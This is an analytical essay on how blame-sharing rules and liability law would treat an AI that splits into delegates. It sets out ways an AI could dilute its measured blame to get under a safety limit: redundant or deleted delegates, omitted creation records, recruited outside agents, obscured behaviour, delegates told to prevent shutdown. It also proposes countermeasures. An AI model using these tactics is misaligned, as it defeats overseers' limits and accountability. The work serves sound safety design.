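### Blame based on what an agent expected

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of individual blameworthiness depends on how much the agent expected that acting differently would reduce the risk of harm. It assigned the fishermen almost no blame because each expected that acting differently would barely reduce that risk.

An AI can put its delegates in the fishermen's position deliberately. Suppose it could destroy an archive alone and was certain to succeed, and that holding back would have cost it nothing. Its blame is 1. It then creates a family whose members each expect every other member to act with a probability of 0.9:

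| Size of family | Each member if redundant | Total if redundant | Each member if jointly needed | Total if jointly needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 2.43 |

A redundant member's restraint helps only if all the others fail to act, so each extra member divides every member's blame by ten. The total also falls towards zero, which it does not under Chockler and Halpern's degree. If the members are certain that the others will act, their blame is exactly zero even with only two members.

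The delegates may not even have to be redundant. Because the measure depends on what an agent believed, an AI could tell its only delegate that a hundred others have the same instructions, and the delegate would then expect its own restraint to make no difference. A judge can prevent this by using the beliefs a careful agent would have held, but that doesn't help when the delegates really are redundant. In that case the judge has to consider what the family could have achieved by coordinating, as Friedenberg and Halpern do for groups, which here means preventing the whole loss.

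### Over-blaming and under-blaming in sequences of decisions

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare these approaches for agents that make a series of decisions together. They measure total harm as the gap between the team's expected result and the best result it could have achieved. They call a rule "valid" if the total blame it assigns never exceeds this gap, though it can be less.

In one experiment, four agents move through a graph and choose an upper or a lower level at each step. The team loses a point unless at least m of them choose the lower level, and all four always choose the upper one. The number m is therefore how many agents would have had to change their behaviour together to put things right. The definitions imply these totals, as multiples of the gap:

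| Agents who had to change (m) | But-for test | Banzhaf value | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

The experiment showed the same pattern. When any one agent could have corrected the result alone, the but-for test assigned each agent blame for the whole gap. When a correction took two agents, the but-for test assigned no blame and the Banzhaf value assigned too much. The proposed rule, average participation, never assigns too much blame, but it assigns very little when many agents would have had to change together, as in a team of redundant delegates.

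They gave up the fixed total because it conflicted with incentives. Their performance monotonicity condition requires that an agent's blame not rise when the agent switches to a policy with an equal or better result and the others' policies stay the same. They prove that no rule can satisfy this condition while also keeping the total fixed, treating interchangeable agents equally and leaving null agents unblamed.

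Suppose B wipes an archive, and A could restore it but does not. Either could have prevented the loss, so each carries half the blame. If B also disables the restore function, A could no longer have helped and is null, so B must carry all the blame to keep the total fixed. But the result is equally bad in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires B's blame to be the same. Many people would blame B more for the sabotage, which is a reason to doubt performance monotonicity as well as the fixed total.

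A second experiment tested the condition directly. One agent steers through a grid, and a second agent, using a model of how the first behaves, can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent gets the best results when its model is correct, so a rule that rewards good conduct should blame it least in that case. The but-for test and average participation did so, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values did not. Average participation therefore gives agents better incentives than those two values when the team is fixed, even though it lets a sole culprit halve its share by creating one delegate.

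They also consider a judge who doesn't know the agents' policies exactly. This uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame, a requirement they call Blackstone consistency after the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. A judge can meet it by giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence. In the experiments, this method never over-blamed any agent, but the total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. An AI judged this way would have a reason to make its delegates' behaviour hard to reconstruct.

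More recent work has not settled on one side. Mu and Najib's 2026 framework, for example, keeps a fixed total.

### Full blame for every contributor

The simplest alternative to dividing blame is to give every contributor the full blame for the harm, as Nozick would give each murderer the full sentence. If a sole culprit splits its work among a family of k, each contributing member carries a blame of 1, and the family's total rises from 1 to k. An accomplice outside the family still carries 1, so splitting can't reduce anyone else's blame either.

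The protection depends on how the judge decides who contributed. Under the but-for test, redundant delegates would all escape blame. It is better to count every agent that is not null, because a redundant delegate would still make a difference to a group that lacked the others. A non-null agent can't split into delegates that are all null, so under this rule at least one member of the family always carries full blame.

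That member may not be the original agent, which can still be null if the judge does not count creating or instructing delegates as an action. The designer therefore has to include those acts in the harm function, which fits Nozick's view of persuaders. An agent whose only delegate destroys the archive then carries blame of 1, rather than the 1/2 it would carry under an anonymous rule with a fixed total.

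Joint and several liability is the closest legal equivalent, but it doesn't multiply the total, because the injured party can recover the loss only once. The culprit who pays can often claim contributions from the others, and someone must then divide the loss, which brings back the problem of splitting. Suppose A pays 100 for the two-copy archive and claims a contribution from B. If the contributions are equal, B owes 50, or 33 if A has a delegate. If they follow the Shapley value and the delegate is redundant, B owes 67. (A claim against a delegate is worth nothing if the delegate can't pay.)

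Assigning full blame to everyone also has drawbacks. It treats an agent that deleted one file in a joint attack the same as the agent that planned the attack. It also makes the exact level of a safety limit irrelevant, because a 40 per cent limit and a 90 per cent limit both forbid any contribution. A designer may want to forbid any contribution to preventing a shutdown, but the rule is less suitable for ordinary work, where many agents make small contributions to projects that occasionally go wrong.

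Suppose ten agents are considering a project that would give each a benefit of 0.5 but has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 100. The total benefit is 5 and the expected damage is 1, so the project is worthwhile. If each agent is penalised for all the damage, each faces an expected penalty of 1 and a benefit of only 0.5, so all ten refuse. A single agent that did all the work would gain 5 and face the same expected penalty, so it would go ahead.

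The rule therefore rewards merging more than equal division does. Suppose ten agents are all needed for a harm and nine of them merge. Their total blame falls from nine times the harm to one times the harm under this rule, but only from 90 to 50 per cent of the harm under equal division.

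## Charging delegates' blame to the agent that created them

Giving up the fixed total isn't enough to make an anonymous rule neutral, because a neutral anonymous rule would also have to let a sole culprit off. A designer can instead give up anonymity. A judge who knows which agent created which can charge a delegate's blame to its creator, so an AI can no longer lower its own share by passing part of it to a delegate. Whether the AI can still lower the total depends on when the judge uses that knowledge.

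### Merging before or after the calculation

The judge can compute a share for every agent, as before, and then add the delegates' shares to the creator's, which we can call collecting afterwards. Alternatively, the judge can merge first, replacing the whole family of creator and delegates with a single agent before computing shares.

Suppose an AI splits into a family of k redundant agents, itself included, in the two-copy archive, where B is the only outsider and the loss requires both parts. Before the split, the AI carries 1/2 under each of these rules. With k of at least 2, its charge afterwards is:

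| Rule | Collecting afterwards | Merging first |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 |
| But-for test | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal division | k/(k + 1) | 1/2 |

If the AI is charged with its family's total blame after a rule has divided the blame among all the agents, any flaw in how the rule sets that total remains. Under the Shapley value, a family of three gets only 1/4 of the blame. Equal division errs in the other direction and gives a family of nine 90 per cent of the blame when it caused half of the destruction. That would discourage an AI from dividing up ordinary work, since it would be blamed more for any accident than if it had worked alone.

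Merging first gives 1/2 in every row because the only groups left contain either the whole family or none of it, and a split doesn't change the harm those groups cause. The judge therefore uses the same harm function as before the split, and each rule gives the same answer as it did then. This works even for rules that otherwise fail badly, such as those that excuse small contributions, provided the judge measures the family's contribution as a whole. The judge also doesn't need to find out whether the delegates were redundant or jointly needed. For a family of twenty and one outsider, merging reduces the number of non-empty groups from 2,097,151 to three.

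*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) uses the same operation to find the most important group of people in a network. It replaces the group with one player and takes that player's Shapley value. The members don't have to know each other or agree to cooperate, as long as an outside decision maker can coordinate them. Delegates that take instructions from the same AI fit this description. If a harm needs all n agents, a merged group of c agents has a value of 1/(n − c + 1), whereas its members' separate shares add up to c/n. For a family of three and one outsider, merging lowers the family's total from 3/4 to 1/2.

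Flores and colleagues merge one group at a time and leave everyone else separate, which would not be safe for blame. Suppose the AI has no delegates, but B splits into two jointly needed agents. If the judge merges only the AI's family, three agents are all needed for the harm and the AI carries 1/3, which is below a limit of 40 per cent. If the judge merges B's family too, the AI carries 1/2. The judge therefore has to merge every family, including those of accomplices that are under no limit themselves. (The Owen value does this, and then divides each family's share among its members.)

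Merging first also gives independent agents an incentive to register falsely as creator and delegate, since this can lower their combined blame just as a real merger would. Collecting afterwards doesn't create this incentive, because the judge has already computed their shares separately. As with real mergers, the incentive applies to a developer that pays for both agents, not to an AI that must keep its own charge under a limit.

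### Counting creation as an act

In the earlier calculations, a group could contain a delegate without the agent that created it. In the two-copy archive, a redundant delegate and B could destroy the data even if the original did nothing. But the delegate would not have existed if the original had done nothing. A judge can correct this by counting the creation of delegates as one of the original's actions. The rule stays anonymous because creation enters the harm function like any other action.

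The following shares are worked out here from the orders of arrival, not taken from a published theorem. Suppose the original creates k redundant delegates and leaves the wiping of its copy to them, so the family has k + 1 members. The loss now requires the original, B and at least one delegate. A delegate completes the destruction only if the original and B have both arrived before every delegate, which means that they fill the first two of k + 2 places. This happens with probability 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)). The original and B are interchangeable, so they divide the rest equally. The original's own share is therefore

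1/2 − 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)),

and adding the delegates' blame gives a family share of

1/2 + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The family now carries slightly more blame than the original agent did before the split, so redundant delegates no longer reduce its blame. The family carries 2/3 with one delegate and about 0.51 with nine. The original agent's own share is still only 1/3 with a single delegate, so a 40 per cent limit would exclude the plan only if it applied to the family share.

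In the one-copy archive, where either part is enough, an AI can still reduce its blame by making every delegate necessary. The family's part then requires the creation and the action of every delegate. B carries the blame unless it arrives after all k + 1 family members, so the family's share is 1/(k + 2). Counting creation makes the problem slightly worse here because it adds another necessary step to the family's part.

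With three delegates, the family shares in all four cases are:

| Harm and type of delegate | Creation not counted | Creation counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two-copy archive, redundant | 25% | 55% |
| Two-copy archive, jointly needed | 75% | 80% |
| One-copy archive, redundant | 75% | 45% |
| One-copy archive, jointly needed | 25% | 20% |

In the third row, splitting now brings a small reward instead of a penalty. B escapes blame if the original and at least one delegate arrive before it, which has probability 1/2 − 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). The family's share of the blame equals this probability, and B bears the rest. The family's share is lowest with one delegate, at 1/3.

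The original can also carry out the destruction itself and create delegates it doesn't need. If creating delegates counts, none of them can act without the original, so they are null agents and the original carries 1/2 of the blame in both archives. An AI therefore benefits from a split only if it makes its part of the harm depend on its delegates.

Counting the creation of delegates as an action also helps other rules. Under the but-for test, the original agent could have prevented the loss of the two-copy archive by not launching any delegates, so it scores 1, like B, and carries half the blame. Its Chockler-Halpern degree of responsibility also returns to 1.

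Friedenberg and Halpern hope to extend their one-action model to planning, where agents act several times in sequence. The model would need this extension to assign blame to an AI that launches a delegate, instructs it and later deletes it.

The judge must also decide how far back to look. If the AI created a delegate a month before the incident and the judge examines only the last day, the creation drops out of the harm function. The AI and its delegate then look like two agents that already existed, and if they are redundant, the family's Shapley share in the two-copy archive falls to 1/3. If the judge looks back far enough to include the AI's own creation, its developer also performed a necessary act. The developer, the AI and B then carry 1/3 each, which again puts the AI below 40 per cent. Merging also needs a starting point, because a judge who charges every agent's blame to its creator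 would charge the AI's blame to its developer and leave the AI with none. A rule meant to limit the AI therefore has to define the family as the AI and the agents descended from it.

### Employers and employees in court

Courts have long faced a similar choice. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. When an outsider also contributed to the injury, the court has to decide whether to count the employer and employee as one party or two.

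*Chilcote v. Von Der Ahe Van Lines* (Supreme Court of Maryland, 1984) concerned a three-vehicle collision in which the negligence of a removal van's driver and another motorist, Amos Webb, injured the third driver. Webb settled for $18,500 under a release that reduced the plaintiffs' claim by his equal share of the damages, which a jury later put at $110,000. If the van's driver, his employer and Webb each counted separately, Webb's share was a third and the plaintiffs could collect about $73,300 from the driver and employer. If the driver and employer counted as one, Webb's share was a half and the plaintiffs could collect $55,000 from them.

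The court merged the driver and the employer first, which gave them a single share of one half under equal division. Counting them separately and collecting afterwards would have left the driver with two thirds of the loss, because in Maryland an employee at fault has to reimburse an employer that pays for the employee's negligence. The court thought merging fairer in a state that did not apportion liability by fault, because separate shares would shift part of Webb's responsibility to the driver.

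The opinion describes an earlier Maryland case in which counting each potential defendant separately would have had an even stranger result. A taxi had hit a streetcar driven by a trainee under an instructor's supervision. There were two potential defendants on the taxi's side, its owner and driver, and three on the streetcar's side, the company, trainee and instructor. The court ordered the taxi's owner to pay half. Under a separate count, the owner would have owed 20 per cent, or 40 per cent if it also had to pay its driver's share. The streetcar company's side would have owed 60 per cent rather than half because the company had assigned an instructor.

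The rule also appears in a 1938 draft of the Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act, a model law for American states, which counted a wrongdoer and anyone liable for them without fault as one. The drafters left this out of the 1939 version, but a revised act in 1955 provided that "the collective liability of some as a group" should form a single share if equity requires it. The 1955 act needed this clause because it divided liability equally among the people liable. According to the law review article *Comparative Contribution*, which reprints Florida's version of the act, courts were not to consider relative degrees of fault.

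The drafters' comment applies the clause to employers and employees, co-owners of property, and people in a joint enterprise. Members of a joint enterprise may be independent agents who chose to work together, and they too could pay less if a court counted them as one. The words "if equity requires" let a court refuse to combine them, but the clause provides no test for deciding when to refuse.

Section 876 of the California Code of Civil Procedure divides a judgment equally among those liable, but gives a group a single share if its members are liable "solely for the tort of one of them or of another". The single share would often not apply to an AI that splits on purpose. An employer who had no part in a driver's accident is liable only for the driver's negligence, whereas an AI that plans the destruction of an archive and assigns the steps to delegates has itself done wrong. *Chilcote*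 likewise limits its holding to employers whose liability is vicarious. A blame rule would need to give a creator and its delegates a single share even when the creator is at fault, since those cases matter most.

### From equal shares to percentages of fault

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act of 1977 replaced equal shares with percentages of fault. A jury or judge sets each party's percentage by considering the nature of its conduct and the strength of the causal link between that conduct and the damage. The percentages must add up to 100. The act still lets the court treat two or more persons as a single party. The official comment, reprinted in the Missouri case *Gustafson v. Benda* (1983), gives as examples a principal and agent, the driver and owner of a car, and the manufacturer and retailer of a product.

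This provision matters because splitting an agent can change its total percentage of fault. Two reckless copies of an agent may look twice as bad as one. If a jury finds an AI, its delegate and B equally reckless, the AI and its delegate together bear 2/3 of the fault, but if the jury treats them as one party, it may well assign them 1/2. The Arizona statute reproduced as PocketLaw's *Pro rata shares* also keeps the single-share clause while basing the shares on relative fault.

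The other way to dilute a share is to add outsiders. The comment on the 1977 act notes that each additional party at fault lowers the percentage left for the others, and presents this as a benefit because defendants then have a reason to bring in everyone who may be liable. In court, the added parties must actually have been at fault, unlike the bystanders who dilute an AI's blame under equal division.

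### Shares that nobody can collect

A delegate may have no money, or may no longer exist, when the judge assigns the blame. The 1977 act reallocates an uncollectible share to the other parties at fault, in proportion to their percentages. In the act's example, a claimant with damages of $10,000 is 40 per cent at fault, and two defendants are 30 per cent at fault each. If one defendant can't pay its $3,000, the claimant absorbs $1,714 of it and the other defendant $1,286, a 4-to-3 split. The act's comment defends this as a compromise between ordinary joint and several liability, which would put the whole risk of nonpayment on the defendants who can pay, and abolishing that liability, which would put it on the claimant. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher* (1994) adds that the defaulting party still owes its share to those who covered it.

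Reallocating the share of a delegate that can't pay sometimes undoes a split. If an AI (A), its delegate and B each owe 1/3 of a loss, A and B divide the delegate's share equally and end up with 1/2 each, as they had before the split. But this depends on the three shares being equal. Suppose A and B have weights of 6 and 4 and divide a loss of 100 in proportion, so A owes 60. A then passes 5 of its 6 units of weight to a delegate without assets, which makes the shares 10 for A, 50 for the delegate and 40 for B. Reallocating the delegate's 50 in the ratio of 1 to 4 adds 10 to A's share and 40 to B's, so A pays 20 and B pays 80. The split has cut A's payment by two thirds, although under the proportional rule A and its delegate together still owe 60 until the delegate fails to pay.

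To prevent this, the court would have to charge the delegate's share to A alone, or treat A and the delegate as a single party from the start. For a limit on an AI, a delegate that the AI deletes after the job is equivalent to an insolvent one. The deleted delegate's blame must go to the AI that created it, not to whoever remains.

Some states also protect minor parties from reallocation. In the Minnesota case *Gregor v. Clark* (1997), two parties with 6 per cent of the fault each had to absorb another's uncollectible share, but a cap limited the liability of anyone with 15 per cent or less. Like other allowances for small contributions, such a cap rewards splitting. A party with 24 per cent of the fault would qualify for the cap by becoming two parties with 12 per cent each, unless the court treated them as one.

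### Firms that divide themselves

Firms have had a reason to split into separate companies ever since the law began limiting owners' liability for a company's debts. They usually do it to protect assets rather than to dilute their percentage of the blame. Suppose a firm owns ten tankers worth 10 million each, and one causes 60 million in damage. A single company that owns all ten can pay in full. If each tanker belongs to its own subsidiary, the subsidiary at fault bears 100 per cent of the liability but has only 10 million to pay with.

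Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, finds that shipping has moved towards this structure over several decades. Firms have divided their fleets into one-ship subsidiaries, registered them in countries with lax rules, and changed a ship's flag again before its last voyage to the scrapyard. His tests suggest that avoiding responsibility is a dominant motive. The legal guide *Admiralty Practice* describes the one-ship company as a legitimate business arrangement, and reports that courts won't disregard its separate legal status without evidence of fraud. The law therefore treats the creator and its delegates as separate by default, even though the ownership is often traceable.

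The evidence from other industries is less direct. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that large firms move dangerous tasks out to smaller ones when workers' exposure to a hazard can cause disease many years later. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives firms time to prepare. Their regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980 links changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, find that firms facing claims over hazardous materials are less likely to keep all stages of production in-house, and that small firms' production in those industries rises. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

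Counts of small firms can't show that a large firm split, because a new company in a risky industry might be a spin-off, a contractor or an unrelated competitor. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compares US states with stricter and looser pollution liability. It finds that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, after allowing for the possibility that releases also influence which states adopt it. It concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

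A Supreme Court decision let researchers study what happens when parent companies suddenly gain more protection from liability for their subsidiaries. The US law on cleaning up toxic sites did not specify when a parent has to pay for its subsidiary's pollution, and regional courts used three tests. Some held a parent liable if it had the authority to control the subsidiary, others if it actually controlled it, and the rest required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests and ruled that a parent has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting facility itself.

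Akey and Appel (2018), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where the decision improved the parent's protection with plants in regions that already used the strictest test. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by nearly 10 per cent in the first group relative to the second. Plants without a parent showed no such change, so a local economic shock is an unlikely explanation. The subsidiaries' plants did not measurably change their output, but they became 12 to 25 per cent less likely, relative to the average, to improve their processes in ways that reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, which were the most likely to face cleanup costs they couldn't pay.

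The plants report their own emissions, although the Environmental Protection Agency checks the data for errors. The 2021 *Journal of Finance* paper also concerns subsidiaries that already existed, so it measures how carefully parents run them, not how many they create. This effect on care is a separate reason to charge creators with their delegates' blame, because an AI that doesn't answer for its delegates has less reason to build careful ones, even if it never set out to dilute its blame.

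### Records of who created whom

When an incident involves many agents, the share of blame assigned can depend heavily on whether a rule counts each agent separately or treats a family of agents as one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). If the blame were divided equally, each agent would carry 1/700 of it, or about 0.14 per cent. If the same number of agents formed one family and were counted together, that family would carry all of it.

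To merge a family, a judge needs a record of its members. Each agent's identifier could include its creator's identifier, the time of creation and the source of its instructions, so that the judge could follow the chain back to the AI under the limit. The platform that runs the agents would have to write these records, because an AI that wants to dilute its blame has a reason to leave entries out. One missing entry is enough to dilute it. If an AI in the two-copy archive has a redundant delegate missing from the records, the judge sees three independent agents, and the AI's Shapley share is 1/6 instead of 1/2.

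The judge could presume that any agent without a record belongs to the AI's family. An AI would then have no reason to hide a delegate, but it could also be blamed for agents it didn't create. Suppose a harm needs the AI, an unrecorded independent agent and B. The AI should carry 1/3 of the blame, but it would carry 1/2 because the judge would count it and the unrecorded agent as one family. This error may be acceptable for a safety limit, since the AI can avoid it by working only with agents that have records. It is harder to justify for a penalty, particularly if an accomplice can remove its own record and so shift its blame onto the AI.

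Identifiers also work only if everyone can recognise when an agent is created. Hudson's work on corrigibility leaves open which actions count as creating one, which matters here too. An AI might start a copy of itself, send a long prompt to a model that is already running, or persuade a person to launch a new agent. In the last case, an accurate record would name the person as the creator, so the record has to cover instructions as well as launches.

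### When a delegate is independent

A delegate may eventually act on its own behalf, so it would be unreasonable to charge its creator with the delegate's blame forever. The three tests that American courts applied to parent companies before 1998 are possible ways to decide when to stop, but an AI could exploit each of them.

An AI could avoid blame most easily under the *Bestfoods* standard. A parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget, monitor its performance and set its general policies without becoming liable. An AI could supervise its delegates in the same way, tell them to prevent a shutdown, and leave the details to them. The test of actual control is stricter, but the AI can still avoid blame by giving its delegates more discretion. Under the test of authority to control, it has to give up the power to stop or redirect them to avoid blame. That would be the worst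 outcome for safety, because the AI would have an incentive to release delegates that it can't call back.

A test based on creation alone avoids this problem, since an AI can't undo having created a delegate. But it also blames the creator when other agents interfere with the delegate. Suppose A creates a delegate to tidy files, and B takes control of it and uses it to wipe an archive. The loss required both the delegate and B's takeover, so if the judge merges A with its delegate, A gets half the blame for creating an ordinary tool.

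Employment law limits an employer's liability to what employees do in the course of their work, and a designer could adopt a similar limit. The creator would be blamed for its delegates' actions by default, but could avoid that blame by proving that another agent had redirected them. Without this burden of proof, an AI could give vague instructions and claim that its delegates had exceeded them. The burden also gives the AI a reason to keep good records and protect its delegates from takeover.

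No test of independence covers agents that were independent from the start. An AI that must answer for its delegates can recruit existing agents instead, much as the firms that Ringleb and Wiggins describe move dangerous work to other companies. In the two-copy archive, suppose A persuades an existing agent, C, to send a second command that would be enough on its own to wipe the copy that A wipes. The Shapley value then gives A and C 1/6 each and B 2/3. A's charge falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and A does not answer for C's share because it did not create C.

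The judge could count A's persuasion as an act, like creation. If C would not have acted without it, C's command could not cause the loss in any group that excludes A, and A could wipe the copy without C's help. A's share returns to 1/2, but C becomes a null agent and carries no blame, although it willingly tried to destroy the data. Nozick's objection to letting off the persuader applies equally to letting off the agent it persuaded.
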